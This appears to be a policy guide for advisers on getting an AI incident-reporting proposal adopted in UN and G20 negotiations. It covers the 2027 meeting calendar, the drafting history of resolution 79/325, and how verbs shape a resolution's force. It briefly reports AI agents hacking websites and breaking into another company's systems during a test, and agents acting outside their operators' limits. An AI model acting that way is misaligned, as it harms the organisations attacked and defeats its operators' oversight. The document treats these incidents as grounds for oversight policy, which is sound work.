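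| Revisions | Governments propose changes, and the co-facilitators issue new drafts | A changed or rescued phrase | A sponsor, its allies and any government that might object |
| Adoption | The co-facilitators circulate a final text, and the Assembly adopts it by consensus or vote | Very little beyond a sentence in a government's speech | All governments, or a majority in a vote |

An adviser who persuades one co-facilitator during scoping has persuaded half of the people who will write the draft. After the first draft, a government sponsoring an addition has to propose it in front of every other delegation, and some of them will want something in return. Near the end, even governments that like an idea may oppose it because they fear that one new sentence will encourage others to reopen sentences already agreed. Co-facilitators often finish with a "silence procedure", under which the text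 stands unless a government objects by a deadline. An adviser who wants a change at that point has to ask a friendly government to object and take the blame for the delay.

Early influence takes less effort but can be lost later, as the proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations showed. Early advice can also ask for more than governments are ready to give. The Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, published *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) in January, six months before the first Global Dialogue met. It proposed that the Dialogue work towards a global "roadmap", with an annex on common tests for frontier models. The first Dialogue ended with an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, according to the Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). A roadmap may still come, since the Center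 expected the work to take several years, but publishing early did not make governments ready to negotiate one.

No experiment has measured how much less effort it takes to influence a negotiation early than late. The argument for advising early is based on how these negotiations work and on cases like the ones above.

### How the Bridgetown window opened

Kingdon's three streams are easy to find in the months before the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November 2026. The problem stream began with the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reported further hacking incidents, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

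Developers added their own warnings in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew 153 million views in 36 hours. A few days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. The Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that António Guterres used these warnings almost at once, telling governments that they could not ignore concerns from people working directly on the technology. Amandeep Singh Gill told Goldberg that the summit grew out of concern about AI models that had hacked into websites, including public ones.

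Proposals were available too. Guterres had suggested a framework for managing AI risk to the General Assembly in September, and both the Finnish and Norwegian call and the Paris Call were circulating. The politics were favourable, at least among governments that do not build frontier AI. Gill said the summit "capitalises on that momentum", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Barbados was also a useful host because nobody could suspect it of protecting its own AI companies.

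One of the summit's two roundtables covered risk management, including how countries can learn from incidents, and the other covered access and inclusion. The hosts left out military AI. They then called for a multilateral AI risk management framework, which would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Gill had described the idea beforehand as something governments could use to build their own safety systems, rather than a treaty or regulation.

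The most useful statement for the incident-reporting proposal came from UN Secretary-General Guterres, who said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). If another delegation asks why the scheme covers near misses, a sponsor can now cite him.

### What the summit left open

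The summit's organisers had not planned an agreement among governments, and the deadline in their call is uncertain. Mediafax, citing AFP, quotes Guterres asking member states to develop the framework within the next year. In the UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026), he asks them to "begin discussions" on one, a weaker request that a government wanting to go slowly will quote.

The participants did not pledge money to support the call either, as far as the published accounts show. According to Xinhua, they urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries and suggested shared regional pools of AI processors.

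Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. He promised to recommend the subject to his successor, but governments had not yet chosen one when the summit met, according to an AFP report reposted in HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. A new Secretary-General may have different priorities and will probably change some senior staff. Kingdon listed such changes among the reasons policy windows close, although they can also open one. An adviser should send the new team a short brief in January rather than rely on Guterres's staff to pass the idea on.

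The summit could also have closed the window by letting leaders feel that they had dealt with the problem. Events in Britain soon made that less likely. A cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline in late November, and on 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used AI tools. He also cited a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its staff are "highly uncertain" but believe that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

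Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four "guardrails" for it, one of which is for developers to tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. So within a week of Bridgetown, there was a second body that might adopt the proposal for incident reporting. But the United States is also a member of the G20, and *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), from the Associated Press, contrasts Burnham's plan with President Trump's claim that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president.

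### The 2027 calendar

Four meetings in 2027 could take up incident reporting. An adviser should check each date with the organisers, because even senior officials get them wrong. Gill told Goldberg that the 2027 G20 summit in Manchester would take place in December, but the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) and Bloomberg's *UK Confirms Burnham’s Former Fiefdom of Manchester to Host G20* (2026) both give 27 and 28 November. The 2026 G20 summit is in December, on the 14th and 15th in Doral, Florida, according to 72news.ru's *Премьер Британии* (2026).

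The deadlines in the table are estimates, worked out backwards from earlier negotiations.

| Meeting | Date | Whom to reach | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Global Dialogue, New York | 3–4 May 2027 | The co-chairs, through Costa Rica or Kenya | Mid-January |
| Review of the Global Digital Compact, New York | September 2027, day not yet published | Whoever writes the first draft, through the same sponsors | End of February |
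| AI summit, Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | The Swiss government's delegate for the summit | End of March |
| G20 summit, Manchester | 27–28 November 2027 | The AI Security Institute, then the British officials who prepare the leaders' text | January for the Institute, end of June for the officials |

**The Global Dialogue** leaves the least time for advice. Consultations for the first Dialogue began in January 2026 and lasted six months, according to IT-Online (2026). If the new co-chairs also begin in January, they will have only four months. The co-chairs are Cha Ji-hoon, South Korea's ambassador to the UN, and Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue*.

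The new co-chairs also have a harder task than their predecessors, who could finish with a summary in their own name. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new co-chairs have to consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the review of the Compact. If incident reporting is not among the priority areas in the spring, its supporters will have to argue for it in September without the backing of those understandings. The adviser should therefore approach the ministries in San José and Nairobi in December, so that one of them can raise incident reporting with the co-chairs by mid-January.

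The adviser's study of past incidents should be public by the end of January, because the Panel's members will need to finish reading new research some weeks before they present their annual report in May. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes the resolution in which governments decided to hold the 2027 Dialogue alongside the UN's yearly forum on science, technology and innovation. Officials from science ministries will be in New York that week, and many of them would have to run a reporting office at home.

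**The review of the Compact** matters most, because governments could use it to give UN staff a task. Governments adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, six months after its zero draft. On the same timetable, a first draft for the review would appear in March 2027, before the Dialogue meets. The drafters may prefer to wait for the common understandings, but an adviser who counts on that could miss the first draft. Sponsors should therefore have the wording by the end of February. The adviser may also have to decide in March whether to switch to the OECD.

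**The Geneva summit** takes place seven weeks after the Dialogue. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* lists its two priorities as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that preparations have started and that the Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out these priorities. The summit has no staff to run a reporting scheme, so a more suitable request is for each participating government to name an office to receive incident reports.

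Preparation for the G20 summit has begun. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the meeting in Florida. If they cover incident reporting, the adviser should send comments in January, while officials can still change a definition. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act. His office also has other ideas to consider, including a set of AI principles that King Charles launched on 4 December and that executives from several AI companies helped to write, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles include shared responsibility for foreseeable harms but are not meant to shape regulation.

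Trying all four meetings is worthwhile even if each is unlikely to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

1 − 0.8^4 = 59%

The real figure would be lower, since the same few governments could object everywhere. But one success can also make the next more likely. A sentence that governments accept in May is easier to repeat in June, and by September a sponsor could ask for staff to carry it out.

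### What delay costs

The Advisory Body's final report, published in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel. The Panel presented its first findings almost 22 months later, in July 2026, which was quick by UN standards. Governments spent 11 of those months turning the proposal into a resolution. Choosing the 40 experts took another five and a half months, and the experts needed about five to write and present their report.

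AI changed a good deal in the meantime. One way to estimate how much is to use the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. If that length doubles every *d* months, then over a delay of *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

With a doubling time of four months, a 22-month delay allows five and a half doublings, or about 45-fold growth. With a doubling time of 196 days, it allows about 3.4 doublings, or about 11-fold growth.

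The faster rate is close to two published estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026), and Anthropic gives roughly four months (*When AI builds itself*, 2026). The slower rate comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which covers the period since 2019 and tasks that systems complete half the time. METR found faster growth from 2024 onwards, so 11-fold is probably too low for these 22 months.

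Nobody can confirm the higher figure, however. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. A system that began with one-hour tasks would stay within that limit after 11-fold growth but far exceed it after 45-fold growth. The calculation also shows only how quickly the subject of the advice can change, not how much harm the delay did.

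The same calculation applies to incident reporting. If governments accept the idea in September 2027 and then take as long as they took over the Panel, the first shared lessons would circulate in July 2029, 31 months after December 2026. If the trends continued, task lengths would by then have grown about 28-fold at the slower rate and more than 200-fold at the faster one. These figures are not forecasts, since a trend may well break within 31 months. But task lengths would grow by 11% to 19% during each month of delay if the trends held, which is a reason to use existing offices rather than spend half a year appointing a new committee.

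Advice that depends on the abilities of current models will probably be out of date before governments adopt it. An adviser might suggest, for example, that companies report incidents only when they involve agents that can work alone for eight hours. That threshold could exclude most systems when the adviser writes it and almost none two years later. A rule based on what happened lasts longer, because an agent that acts outside the limits its operator set is worth reporting however long it worked.

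Details that have to change with the technology, such as the fields on the reporting form, belong in an annex that technical experts can revise every year without a new resolution. Findings about particular models are still useful as evidence of what has gone wrong, if the adviser dates them and the proposal doesn't depend on them.

### Whether a crisis produces bad rules

Critics of this kind of planning object that frightened people write poor rules. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the UN Security Council passed a resolution that obliged every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism but did not define terrorism. Human rights groups have complained ever since that some governments used the resolution to justify laws against their opponents. Frightened negotiators also tend to prepare for the accident that has just happened. After the events of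 2026, they might write a scheme that covers AI agents breaking into computers but overlooks a medical AI system that gives dangerous advice.

Governments can also achieve things in a crisis that they would not otherwise attempt. G20 leaders first met during the financial crisis of 2008. According to the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, their 2009 London summit produced pledges of more than $1 trillion and prevented a global depression. The UK hosted that summit, so it has an interest in making this claim, and central banks deserve part of the credit. Pledging money quickly is also easier than writing a good definition quickly.

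The closest precedent for incident reporting comes from nuclear power. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet authorities said nothing in public for two days, until monitoring stations in Sweden had detected the radiation. Five months later, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that requires countries to notify one another of such accidents, and it came into force within another month. They could work so fast partly because specialists had already drafted much of the content for voluntary guidelines on reportable events, which the agency published in 1985. This is much as Kingdon's theory would suggest.

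But the convention covers only accidents that might carry a significant amount of radiation across a border, so it excludes near misses that stay inside a power station. Negotiators working in a crisis are likely to narrow an AI scheme in the same way, because the public wants to hear about disasters and few voters will notice if near misses are dropped from a draft. A sponsor should therefore decide in advance not to give up coverage of near misses, and ask for a review after two years in case the rest of the text reflects one accident too closely.

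The adviser can keep a one-page version of the proposal ready, so that after the next incident a sponsor could have it within two days with only the opening paragraph changed. That paragraph should claim no more than investigators know. When Burnham told Parliament that AI tools had enabled the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the authorities had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If an adviser had used that attack to argue for incident reporting and investigators later found another cause, opponents would have a reason to dismiss the proposal.

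## Writing a recommendation that can pass through negotiation

A sponsor with a one-page proposal still needs a sentence to put before other governments. "Governments should cooperate on AI incidents" would be easy to agree with, but it leaves unclear who has to do what. The sentences that get through a UN negotiation tend to be dull, because diplomats reuse wording, tasks and budgets that their governments have accepted before.

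### The parts of a usable recommendation

An adviser can check a draft recommendation for seven parts.

| Part | What it settles | In the incident-reporting proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Who has to act | Member governments and the UN Secretary-General |
| Verb | How firmly governments commit the addressee | "Encourages" for governments, "requests" for the Secretary-General |
| Task | What counts as having done it | Name an office for reports; circulate the lessons |
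| Legal basis | Why the body may deal with the subject | The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325 |
| Cost and payer | Who loses money if the text passes | About $1 million a year for the UN's part, from voluntary contributions |
| Date | When someone can check | 31 March 2028 |
| Fallback | What the sponsor will accept if the full text fails | Adding incidents and near misses to the lessons that governments already share |

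The $1 million is an illustrative figure that would cover a UN team of three and some translation. Companies and national offices would pay most of the scheme's cost.

A recommendation must be addressed to a body with the power to carry it out. "The UN should require AI companies to report incidents" fails because only national or EU law can require companies to report. Advisers should put any fallback position in a private note to the sponsor, because other governments will treat a fallback in a public brief as the opening offer.

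### Verbs and their force

Each operative paragraph of a UN resolution opens with a verb, and diplomats may spend hours on that verb. The table shows how governments used the main verbs in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly resolution that set up the Panel and the Global Dialogue.

| Verb | Addressee | Task | Practical force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes, decides | The Assembly itself | Create the Panel; hold the Dialogue every year | Takes effect on adoption |
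| Requests | The Secretary-General | Run an open call and recommend 40 experts | UN staff treat it as an instruction |
| Requires | Candidates for the Panel | Disclose conflicts of interest | A condition of appointment |
| Invites | The President of the Assembly | Appoint two co-chairs for each Dialogue | Polite, but normally followed inside the UN |
| Encourages | Governments, companies, donors and UN agencies | Give money or help | Nobody is at fault for doing nothing |

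The General Assembly cannot give orders to agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO, which have their own member states and governing bodies, so governments only "encourage" them.

The rule on conflicts of interest shows how much one verb can matter. Under the zero draft of March 2025, candidates "shall" disclose their interests. The UN General Assembly's second revision, dated 4 June, only "encourages" disclosure, so a candidate with shares in an AI company could have chosen not to disclose them. On 24 June the verb became "requires", and it was not changed again.

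An adviser should also read past the opening verb, because a strong verb can introduce a weak task. The last paragraph of the resolution begins with "decides", but governments decided only that the continuation of the Panel's terms "may be considered" in 2027. Until the third revision, the drafts had said that the Panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed".

### Agreed language, mandates and money

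Diplomats work under instructions, so they have to send any new sentence to their capital, where several ministries may want to change it. If their government accepted the same sentence last year, they can usually agree to it during the meeting, and a colleague who objects has to explain what has changed.

Developing countries gained from this in June 2025. In the second revision of the UN General Assembly's draft, one of the Global Dialogue's subjects was "capacity gaps". The third revision had a long clause on bridging AI divides, access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing. More than 30 words of the clause match a sentence in the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, which every delegation had accepted nine months earlier. The clause reached the final resolution unchanged.

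Outsiders can use the same method. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, sent the co-facilitators paragraph-by-paragraph comments and edits on the zero draft (*ICC Response to Zero Draft modalities*, ICC (2025)). It objected to calling the Dialogue an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform" and proposed going back to the Compact's phrase, "governments and all relevant stakeholders". It also wanted the text to make clear that the Panel would not do new research. The resolution includes both changes, but not the mentions the federation requested of intellectual property, the OECD and national AI safety institutes. Others may have asked for the same changes, so this doesn't prove that the federation caused them, but the edits that succeeded either restored an old phrase or narrowed a task.

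Agreed language keeps the limits of the text it came from. A sponsor who reuses the resolution's wording on sharing "lessons learned" also accepts its restriction to non-military AI.

Existing mandates matter for a similar reason. If a UN office already has authority to do something, governments can ask it to do a little more without arguing over whether the UN should work in the field at all. Proposing a new office reopens that argument and leads agencies to compete for the job.

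Under the General Assembly's rules, governments cannot vote on a resolution that would cost the UN money until the Secretary-General has estimated the cost and the budget committee has had a chance to comment. Every member state sits on that committee, which usually works by consensus, so a government that lost an argument about AI can reopen it there by objecting to the spending. Negotiators usually avoid this by adding the phrase "within existing resources". In the zero draft, the Secretary-General was to provide the "necessary support" for the Panel, but by June he was to facilitate "appropriate" support "within existing resources and mandate". The change made the text easier to adopt but left the Panel dependent on donors.

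### The Advisory Body's seven recommendations

The scientific panel began as a function not yet assigned to any institution. The Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 listed seven functions that a future institution might perform, including horizon scanning for risks (UN AI Advisory Body press release, 2023). Governments could discuss this list without deciding who would do the work.

The final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), turned the functions into seven proposals for things to create:

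1. An international scientific panel on AI
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, held twice a year
3. An exchange for AI standards
4. A network for developing countries' AI capacity
5. A global fund for AI
6. A global framework for AI data
7. An AI office in the UN secretariat

The recommendation gives the panel a clear task, in wording that a diplomat could mostly copy. Volunteer experts would write an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. They would also publish a quarterly digest on how AI could help with development goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged.

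"We recommend the creation of" a panel also leaves out who should create it, by when and with what money. The panel would also rely on an AI office that did not exist and was itself proposed in the seventh recommendation. Governments that took this literally could not have accepted the panel without the office. An adviser with several proposals should make sure each can work without the others, because governments will choose among them.

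The second recommendation contains a direct precursor of the incident-reporting proposal. One purpose of the policy dialogue was to "share voluntarily significant AI incidents" that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of state agencies to respond. Governments accepted the dialogue, but neither the Compact's passage on AI nor resolution 79/325 contains the word "incidents". Only the sharing of "best practices and lessons learned" remains. Nobody has published the reason for the omission. Even if governments had kept incident sharing, the Advisory Body's threshold would have excluded near misses, and probably also the attack on Hugging Face, since companies rather than state agencies dealt with most of it.

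### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

The final report came out three days before leaders adopted the Compact, too late to change it. Since April 2024, governments had been negotiating a draft that included a scientific panel, so the Advisory Body's influence must have come through its interim report and its contacts during the talks.

In the Compact, governments committed to establish a "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with balanced geographic representation". They did not specify its size, rules, secretariat or reporting frequency. Instead, they asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, during the session that had just begun, to work out the terms for the Assembly to adopt. The wording on the global fund was more cautious. Governments asked the Secretary-General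 to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the Advisory Body's idea for a fund into account, but did not commit to creating one.

The co-facilitators, from Costa Rica and Spain, consulted governments in January and February 2025. According to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*, delegates then held five readings of the zero draft between 1 April and 12 May, and three more of the first revision. The table tracks the two questions that changed most: how to choose the experts and what role governments would have afterwards.

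| Text | How the experts are chosen | Role of governments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body's recommendation, September 2024 | Not specified | Discuss the reports at the policy dialogue |
| Compact, September 2024 | Not specified, apart from geographic balance | Not specified |
| Elements paper, 28 February 2025 | Open nominations, overseen by a selection committee | Suggest subjects through the Dialogue |
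| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20; the Assembly elects 40 others to an advisory committee | Suggest subjects through the Dialogue |
| First revision, 15 May | An independent committee of 20 appoints all 40 | A "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year and gives the Panel its views |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends 40 and the Assembly appoints them, with attention to governments' nominations | Question the co-chairs once a year |
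| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two experts of one nationality | Question the co-chairs up to twice a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | No mention of governments' nominations; at most two from one affiliation | The same |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Governments' nominations restored; at most two of one nationality or affiliation | The same |

The proposed Plenary on AI stayed in the draft resolution for less than three weeks. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes it as a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would also elect half of the appointment committee. According to Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a link between governments and the Panel close to this one, and richer countries opposed it. In a letter published by the UN (2025), the co-facilitators wrote that they had based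 the second revision on governments' edits and on "bridging proposals" for the points in dispute. They dropped the Plenary and gave the final say on appointments to the Assembly as a whole. Governments seem to have given up influence over the Panel's work in exchange for keeping some over its membership.

Civil society groups had welcomed the independent appointment committee, and Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation, called the second revision a "clear regression" towards control by states. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had put forward a different design. Starting from the zero draft's second paragraph, it proposed a council of 40 member states above the expert committee. Citing paragraph numbers was good practice, because delegates could see at once where the idea belonged. But the council would have given governments a larger formal role than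 richer countries were ready to accept, and the resolution does not include it.

On 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent governments the fourth revision and put it under silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision on 1 August, so somebody almost certainly objected. The resolution the Assembly adopted again included governments' right to nominate experts.

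### What governments removed or left open

**Early warning** was the first task to disappear from the drafts. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the early consultations, included horizon scanning and "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies" among the Panel's tasks. The zero draft had only "timely and adaptive outputs", and the first revision no longer contained the word "capabilities". These were the phrases closest to long-term AI risk, but a more general permission turned out to matter more. Governments let the Panel write thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", and its members used that freedom in 2026 to write about loss of control.

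Each draft described **the secretariat** more vaguely. The Advisory Body wanted its proposed AI office to serve as secretariat, with help from agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that the co-facilitators first named the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the ITU and UNESCO. By June all three names had gone, and the resolution mentions only "system-wide capacities", including a working group to which many UN agencies belong. Governments had not wanted the digital office to have the role, but they did not forbid it, and in March 2026 Guterres announced a secretariat drawn from the same three bodies. A government that wants to keep an office from taking on a task therefore has to name another office to do it.

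Governments could not agree on rules of procedure, so the Panel's members had to write their own. Critics can question these rules because no government has approved them.

The planned outcome of the 2027 talks changed with almost every draft. In May 2025 it was a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt. In early June it was a chapter on AI within the review of the Compact, and three weeks later it was a separate resolution. The UN General Assembly's fourth revision called for "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration. Governments finally settled for "consultations" to agree on "common understandings", which could take up one paragraph or ten pages. Supporters of incident reporting can use this uncertainty, because they don't have to compete for space in a fixed format to include a short sentence about incidents.

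### Whether specific recommendations are harder to pass

One resolution is not enough to show whether specific wording is generally harder to get through negotiation. Researchers have studied the question in other settings, none involving AI.

The largest body of data comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns examining one another's human rights records. The government under review receives recommendations from other governments and says which it accepts. In the first round, from 2008 to 2012, governments accepted about three-quarters of more than 20,000 recommendations. In *The Universal Periodic Review*, the political scientist Edward McMahon (2012) sorted recommendations by how much they demanded, mainly using the verb. The least demanding used verbs such as "continue" or "consider", while the most demanding called for a government to "ratify" a treaty or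 "abolish" a punishment. Governments accepted nearly all recommendations to continue what they were doing, and were much readier to accept general requests than specific ones.

Wording probably doesn't explain all of this difference. Specific recommendations often concern the death penalty or treaties that a government has already refused to join, and vaguer language would not have changed its mind. Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise to act on it. *Beyond Promises* (2014), by UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that follows the process, found that about half of the recommendations it checked had led to at least some action by the middle of the cycle. It is easy to judge that a government has "strengthened efforts", so vague recommendations may look more successful than they are.

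Who makes a recommendation also matters. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten (2018), in *The relational politics of shame*, compared recommendations with very similar content and found that governments accepted them more often from strategic partners than from other states. This supports seeking sponsors for an incident-reporting proposal in different regions, so that most delegations hear it from a country they get on with. The finding is weaker evidence about negotiations in which every government has to accept the same text.

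The UN's Joint Inspection Unit is closer to the work of a secretariat. Its inspectors examine how UN organisations are run and address numbered recommendations to their heads or governing bodies. According to the Unit's annual reports, organisations accept roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of these and carry out about four-fifths of the ones they accept. Multiplying the two suggests that between 53% and 60% end in action:

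2/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53 and 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.60

These rates vary from year to year and are reported by the organisations themselves. They also concern matters such as procurement and staff rules, on which the inspectors have a formal right to a reply. An outside adviser on AI has no such right and should expect much lower rates. Still, the figures suggest that once an organisation has formally accepted a task with a named person responsible, it usually acts on it.

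*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities, which had worked with a team of behavioural scientists to test small changes to letters, emails and other messages to residents. The evidence was strong and the cities had asked for it, but they later adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases. The strength of the result made little difference. Adoption depended most on whether the city had tested the change in a message it was already sending. Cities adopted 67% of those changes, but only 12% of those that had needed a new message.

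The three economists attribute the gap mainly to inertia. If a city already posts a yearly reminder, somebody is responsible for it and can keep the better wording the next year. A new letter needs a person to run it, a budget and a reason to continue after the researchers leave. The cities had not chosen at random which trials would use existing messages, so other differences may explain some of the gap. Revising a letter is also far simpler than revising a UN mandate.

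The mechanism seems likely to apply to incident reporting, since ministries have inertia too. Many governments already have a cybersecurity team that receives reports of hacking. Adding a few questions about AI to that team's form is like changing an existing letter, while creating a national AI incident office is like introducing a new letter. The best recommendation is probably one that defines the task specifically and requires little new administration, though no study has tested this combination on a proposal of this kind.

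### The incident-reporting proposal in three versions

As a research finding, the proposal proposes nothing:

In July 2026, AI agents from one company broke into another company's systems during a test. Outsiders know about the attack from the two companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR. No arrangement that includes all UN members requires anyone to share the lessons of such an event.

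A government that opposes having any scheme at all could accept every sentence of this finding. The Panel could also cite it, because it contains no recommendations to governments. It belongs in the adviser's study of past incidents.

The recommendation for a policy brief adds a judgement about what should happen:

> UN member states should use their September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact to ask every government to name, by 31 March 2028, an existing office that will receive reports of serious incidents and near misses from AI developers. UN staff should send the lessons from these reports to all members. The UN's part would cost about $1 million a year, which governments could contribute voluntarily.

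A minister can now see who would act, by when, and who would pay. The recommendation no longer describes the attack, because that description belongs in the paragraph above it, where the reader decides whether there is a problem. The deadline is six months after the review, which is enough time to give an existing team a new task but not to set up a new agency.

The operative paragraph has to work inside a resolution:

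> *Encourages* Member States to designate, by 31 March 2028, an existing office to receive reports from developers of serious artificial intelligence incidents and near misses in the non-military domain, and to share lessons learned in the common format annexed to the present resolution, and *requests* the Secretary-General, within existing resources and mandates and with voluntary contributions that are made public, to circulate those lessons to all Member States, to update the format each year in consultation with technical experts, and to report to the General Assembly at its eighty-fourth session;

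This is harder to read, and most of the changes have a purpose:

- **"Encourages"** replaces "should ask". The General Assembly cannot oblige governments to do this, and a stronger verb would invite the United States to call for a vote.
- **"Requests the Secretary-General"** replaces "UN staff should". The Assembly gives tasks to the head of the secretariat, who decides which officials do them.
- **"Lessons learned"** and **"voluntary contributions that are made public"** come from resolution 79/325. So does the limit to non-military AI, which keeps defence ministries out of the discussion.
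- **"Within existing resources and mandates"** avoids a request for new money from the UN budget. The estimate of $1 million moves to the sponsor's notes, where it is ready for donors.
- **The annex** holds the details most likely to need revision: the definition of a serious incident, which the adviser can base on the OECD's work, and a suggested deadline for companies to report.
- **"Eighty-fourth session"** means the year that starts in September 2029. It gives governments a report to discuss after two years, when the weaknesses of the first version should be visible.

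"Near misses" is the only important idea in the paragraph that has no support in an earlier UN text. The sponsor should expect most objections to be about it and have a short example ready.

The paragraph leaves out the reasons. A sponsor can put them in the preamble, where governments tolerate more general language. It also omits the question of whether a victim can use a report in court, on which Barbados and the American companies are likely to disagree. The full proposal answers that question, but national law would have to implement the answer, and trying to settle it in a resolution could prevent agreement on everything else.

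If the full paragraph fails, the sponsor's private note should offer a smaller change. Where governments speak of sharing "best practices and lessons learned", they could add "including from serious artificial intelligence incidents and near misses". This needs no office, annex or money. It would also restore something the Advisory Body recommended in 2024 and make "near misses" agreed language for the next negotiation.

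### Whether vague text is worth having

The obvious objection to this approach is that it teaches advisers to write recommendations that nobody has to follow. Diplomats can spend a year changing "shall" to "may" and still call the result a success. Human rights groups had reason to worry that each new draft on the Panel contained less than the one before, and a government that has endorsed a weak paragraph can cite it for years as proof that it has dealt with the problem.

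The Panel's history is a partial answer. In the Compact, governments said almost nothing about how the Panel would work. Yet within two years it existed and had published a report, because the vague commitment came with a precise procedure that required a named official to appoint two people, during a particular session, to write the rest. By contrast, the Compact's sentence on capacity-building, in which governments "encourage the development of international partnerships", makes nobody in particular responsible for developing one and sets no deadline for doing so.

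So the adviser can test any weakened text by asking whether an outsider could tell, on a given day, that somebody had not done what it says. The request to circulate lessons passes this test even if the annex is thin and the money uncertain. A sentence in which governments "recognise the importance of learning from AI incidents" fails it. Such a sentence may still be worth a little effort because it can be cited later, but it is not worth conceding something else to get it.

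Leaving details open has drawbacks even when it works. The people who fill the gaps may not be those governments had in mind, as with the Panel's secretariat. Opponents can also exploit the gaps. If governments leave "serious" undefined in the incident scheme, a company could decide that nothing it does is serious. This is a reason to negotiate for the annex before a stronger verb.

Some weakened recommendations are worse than no recommendation. Suppose the other delegations offer Costa Rica a scheme limited to incidents that have already caused harm. It would be specific, cheap and easy to adopt, and some banks and hospitals would learn from it. But it would miss the early warnings that are the main reason for the proposal, and opponents of the proposal could say in every later negotiation that governments had already settled the scope. Costa Rica should accept the offer only if the text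 also sets a date for deciding on near misses. Otherwise it should withdraw the paragraph, keep the nine-word fallback and try again at the OECD.

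## Judging whether the advice was taken up

An adviser and a donor can settle a dispute over whether advice succeeded only if the adviser wrote down beforehand what would count as success. Suppose that in September 2027 governments reject the full paragraph on incident reporting and adopt only Costa Rica's nine-word fallback. The adviser could call this a success because near misses would appear in a UN resolution for the first time, but a donor could call it a failure because no company would have to report anything.

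### Expectations, texts and interviews

The adviser should record the expected level of uptake (mention, framing, adopted text, mandate, money or action), the date by which it should happen, and the document in which anyone could check. One page is enough. Somebody outside the project should get a copy, because people who grade their own work tend to adjust the target to fit what happened.

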